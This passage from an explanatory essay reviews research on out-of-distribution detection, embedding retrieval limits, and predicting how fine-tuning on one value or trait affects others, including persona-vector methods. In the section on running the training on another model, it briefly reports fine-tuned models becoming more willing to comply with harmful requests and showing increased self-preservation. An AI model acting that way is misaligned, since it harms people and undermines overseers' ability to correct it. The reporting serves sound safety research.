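Search engines offer a test of the empirical claim. Many embed a query and look for documents with similar vectors, which works well when the useful documents share the query's subject. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 queries for which vector similarity is not enough. In the mathematics datasets, a document counts as relevant if it involves the same theorem as the query's solution. To make matching by wording harder, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite some of the questions as practical scenarios that need the same theorem, and people checked the rewrites. For other queries, taken from Stack Exchange, annotators added web pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question.

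In 2024, the leading embedding model scored 59.0 on a standard retrieval benchmark and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The need to match by skill doesn't explain the whole drop, because the documents also differ and some of BRIGHT's queries are hundreds of words long. Scores from 2024 are also weak evidence about current embedding models.

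Su and colleagues then had a language model reason about each query before the search, which improved average scores by up to 12.2 points. After such reasoning, a question about guests at a table might include the word "combinations", which also appears in the solutions to similar problems. This supports the objection well, because the search still relied on similarity and only the text it compared had changed. Like demand rating, though, the method depends on a model's judgement of what a problem needs, and a misjudgement will steer the search toward the wrong texts.

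BRIGHT is still in use. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests search methods for AI agents on four of its datasets, and *QReason* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method that reasons about a query before reordering search results. But even a perfect score on BRIGHT would not show that a system can measure demand levels. A search by theorem identifies which ability a problem needs but not how much of it, so it should return both a homework exercise and an olympiad problem if they use the same theorem.

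### Following an embedding through the layers

Mathematics is a particularly hard case for embeddings. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the sum 2 + 3 + 4 with three other expressions.

| Expression | Cosine similarity to the sum |
|---|---|
| Another easy calculation, 8 − 0 + 9 | 0.65 |
| A product of powers of x and y | 0.83 |
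| A long calculation that multiplies, adds and subtracts larger numbers | 0.78 |

The other easy calculation received the lowest score, mainly because it shares fewer tokens with the original.

One chosen example proves little, but the researchers also tested whether distances between embeddings could distinguish five subjects of competition mathematics. They used each subject in turn as the familiar one, which gave twenty pairings. The embeddings separated the subjects well in nine pairings, with an AUROC above 0.78, but hardly at all in seven, with an AUROC below 0.60 (0.50 is chance).

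Embedding the model's answers instead of the questions doesn't solve the problem, because very different questions can have the same answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Across seven kinds of mathematics task, the answers used 14 to 107 different tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, whereas samples of translated text used about 1,000 to 3,000. Wang and colleagues call this crowding "pattern collapse". Embedding full worked solutions also gave uneven results.

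Their remedy was to follow the embeddings through the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces new internal vectors. Write fₗ for the squared Mahalanobis distance, at layer l, from the average vector of an answer's tokens to the same vectors for familiar problems. The trajectory score is the average change from one layer to the next:

S = (1/L) · Σ |fₗ − fₗ₋₁|

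where L is the number of layers. Two answers can end up at nearly the same point but reach it by different routes. In Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers, the vectors changed only slightly up to about layer 20. After that, they soon settled down on familiar problems but kept changing on unfamiliar ones.

A better use of this model's internal vectors made a large difference. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 360 arithmetic word problems, the trajectory score distinguished new problems of the same kind from competition mathematics with an AUROC of 0.99, and from other sets of arithmetic word problems with an AUROC of 0.93. The best older methods reached 0.86 and 0.60.

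Wang and colleagues also come close to defining novelty by ability. They treat a dataset as out-of-distribution if it exceeds the base model's capabilities, whereas capability-relative novelty uses the capability levels the model exercised during value training.

It's less clear that the score measures ability. Its rank correlation with whether Llama2-7B answered correctly was only about 0.15, though the model solved so few problems that a strong correlation would have been hard to find. The score also flagged 96% of the problems in SingleOp, one of the arithmetic datasets, as unfamiliar, even though they take a single operation and the training problems take several. It seems to be very good at detecting that a problem comes from another dataset, but not necessarily that the problem is harder.

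### What does a detector measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a larger model won't fix the underlying problem, even though it should have richer internal features, which might make distances between them more useful. The problem is that a user wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and detectors measure something else. A distance-based detector measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training examples, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose.

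Most of their experiments used image classifiers. A classifier can learn to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When the researchers tested such a classifier on dogs, Mahalanobis distance identified them as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.54. To find the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult pair of datasets, even the largest model's features left an error of more than 5%.

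Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the features that best separated the two datasets. But the features that worked for one unfamiliar dataset made the results worse on others, and no single set was best for every kind of novelty.

Demand ratings have a clear role because they specify in advance which differences matter, but they miss any difference outside their scales, such as a change of language.

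Better prediction of the training data doesn't solve the problem either, which matters for perplexity. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which the training data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data come from one with mean 2. A perfect model of the training data treats −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero treats larger numbers as less likely, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best possible. The quantity that matters is the ratio

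p(x | unfamiliar source) / p(x | training source) = exp(2x − 2)

which rises with x. A model of the training data supplies only the bottom half of this fraction.

The paper's language experiment is less convincing. The researchers took a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another and tested it on a second dataset, SNLI, as unfamiliar data. At the usual threshold, confidence-based detectors classified more than 95% of the SNLI examples as familiar. But SNLI has the same task with different sentences, so a model that can do one dataset can probably do much of the other. For a user who wants to know whether the model can handle an input, classifying those examples as familiar may not be a mistake.

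### Predicting how one value affects another

Representations of values raise a related problem. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model on one value affects its other values. The paper uses 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. One of them, "giving accurate overall impressions rather than technically true but misleading answers", is very close to the broader kind of honesty in the van example.

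The researchers trained copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. One training method used 5,000 example replies per value, and the other used 4,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Existing data provided enough pairs for only 49 values, so the comparison covers training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and another language model scored how well each reply followed the value in question. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the transfer to that value is

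G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

A score that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so G is 0.25. A score that falls from 0.60 to 0.45 loses a quarter of its original value, so G is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether similarity between two values could predict this transfer before training. Similarity between embeddings of one-sentence descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured transfer. The best methods that used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, reached 0.45. Even an ideal similarity score could reach only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on one value may strongly affect a second without the reverse being true.

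One of the successful methods uses persona vectors. To make one, the researchers prompted a model to write replies that support a value and replies that oppose it, and averaged the activations for each set. The persona vector is the difference:

v = mean activation (supporting replies) − mean activation (opposing replies)

Each layer gives a candidate persona vector for a value. In the smaller models, the researchers chose the layer at which adding the vector to the model's activations most strongly pushed its replies towards the value. For the larger models, they used the layer at the same relative depth. The similarity between two values is the cosine between their persona vectors.

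Examples of behaviour work better than descriptions because a description mostly identifies a topic. Among the 66 values, one encourages necessary clarifying questions before a task and another discourages unnecessary ones. Their descriptions share much of their vocabulary, but training on one could easily weaken the other. Replies that follow each value would show the difference. When Liu and colleagues embedded the supporting and opposing replies with the same text-embedding model they had used for the descriptions, the correlation rose substantially, so the choice of what to embed was a large part of the problem. Using activations raised the correlation further.

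The researchers wrote no scenarios for 116 of the 2,145 possible pairs of values, because they found it hard to write a conflict between two nearly identical values. These pairs have similar descriptions, so excluding them could have affected the low result for descriptions. The researchers still measured transfer between those values, using scenarios that set the tested value against others. They report no test of how the exclusion affected the description baseline, but the effect is probably small and may have helped the baseline. For a typical pair, fewer than 2% of the tested value's scenarios set it against the trained value, and in those scenarios the training works against the tested value. The excluded pairs have no such scenarios, so their measured transfer should be slightly higher.

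It could matter more that the researchers had earlier removed overlapping values from their list by hand, cutting it from 99 to 66. Descriptions would probably have predicted transfer between near-duplicates quite well. The 0.05 therefore applies to fairly distinct values, and a more repetitive list might produce a higher figure.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into its conversations. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the persona vectors in the set were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. With description embeddings, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

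All of this concerns transfer between values, not the novelty of an input. A persona vector can help a developer estimate whether training in plain honesty will also discourage misleading statements, but it can't show whether a particular request demands more than the model practised. The models also began value training with the same abilities for every value, so the study doesn't test what happens when a model gains a new ability afterwards.

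### Running the training on another model

A more direct way to predict side effects is to try the training on a different model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, in three models. They fine-tuned each model on 50 examples of one trait and measured how the other 23 changed. The table shows how well several methods predicted those changes.

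| Prediction method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples chosen to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| The models' forecasts of their own changes | 0.24 |

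These figures aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the traits, training and tests all differ. But Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse than a simple experiment on another model, even though it could read the definitions of the traits, the test questions and the scoring rules. So even a very capable reader can't yet infer most of these side effects from a description of the training.

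The third row is a reason to be cautious about the other two high figures. The average effect of training on other traits predicts the changes as well as an instruction to show the trait does, even though it contains no information about that trait. Much of the effect of fine-tuning was therefore a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift closely matched the difference between the finished model and its pretrained version (a correlation of 0.88), as if fine-tuning partly undid the training the company did after pretraining. Similar drift could help explain why harmless training on mathematics weakened refusals in other experiments.

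Surprisingly, fine-tuning on cooperation also made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience also increased their self-preservation. The study is limited because it did each training run only once and used one language model to score nearly all the replies, and because examples written to show a single trait usually show others too.

An earlier version of the experiment also casts some doubt on the simple view that values are directions inside a model. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how far and in what direction each copy's activations had shifted from the original's. Behaviourally opposite traits did not shift the activations in opposite directions. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, largely because the copies shared a general drift. Even after the researchers removed that drift,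 opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs.

Persona vectors avoid some of this problem because they compare two sets of replies within one model, so anything common to both cancels out. That may be why they predict transfer moderately well. Measuring capability-relative novelty requires comparing a model before and after training, which doesn't offer the same protection.

### A record of the earlier model

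Activations describe a model at the time of measurement. To use them for capability-relative novelty, a developer would have to compare the present model with the model that went through value training. The van request shows what happens with each choice of model, assuming the request also appears in the training data and the model processes it the same way each time.

| Model that processes the training example | Model that processes the new request | Measured distance |
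|---|---|---|
| Present model | Present model | Zero, because the texts are identical |
| Saved checkpoint | Saved checkpoint | Zero, for the same reason |
| Saved checkpoint | Present model | Probably above zero, but it includes every change since value training |

Only the last comparison can detect that the model has learned to predict what a buyer infers, but it would also detect a new writing style, a better memory for instructions and any general drift. In the experiment with 24 copies, the shared drift accounted for about half the length of the average change in activations, so it could easily hide the change a developer is looking for. Training may also change what a given direction in the model's activations represents, which would make it misleading to subtract one model's vector from the other's.

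A developer could try to remove the drift by training another copy on neutral examples and subtracting that copy's change. Or the developer could look for a direction that tracks one ability, such as predicting a reader's inferences, and check that it does so at both stages. Either method would require a saved checkpoint and a record of the value-training examples the model handled well. A developer needs the same two things to calculate exercised levels.

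The developer would then have to repeat the measurement each time the model gained an important ability. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that relations between values may stay much the same as models become more capable. The similarities between persona vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the 32-billion-parameter version when both used preference training. But the researchers had excluded values that they couldn't judge from a single exchange, including any that required tools, so their result doesn't show whether these relations stay stable when a new ability lets a model act in ways it never could during value training.
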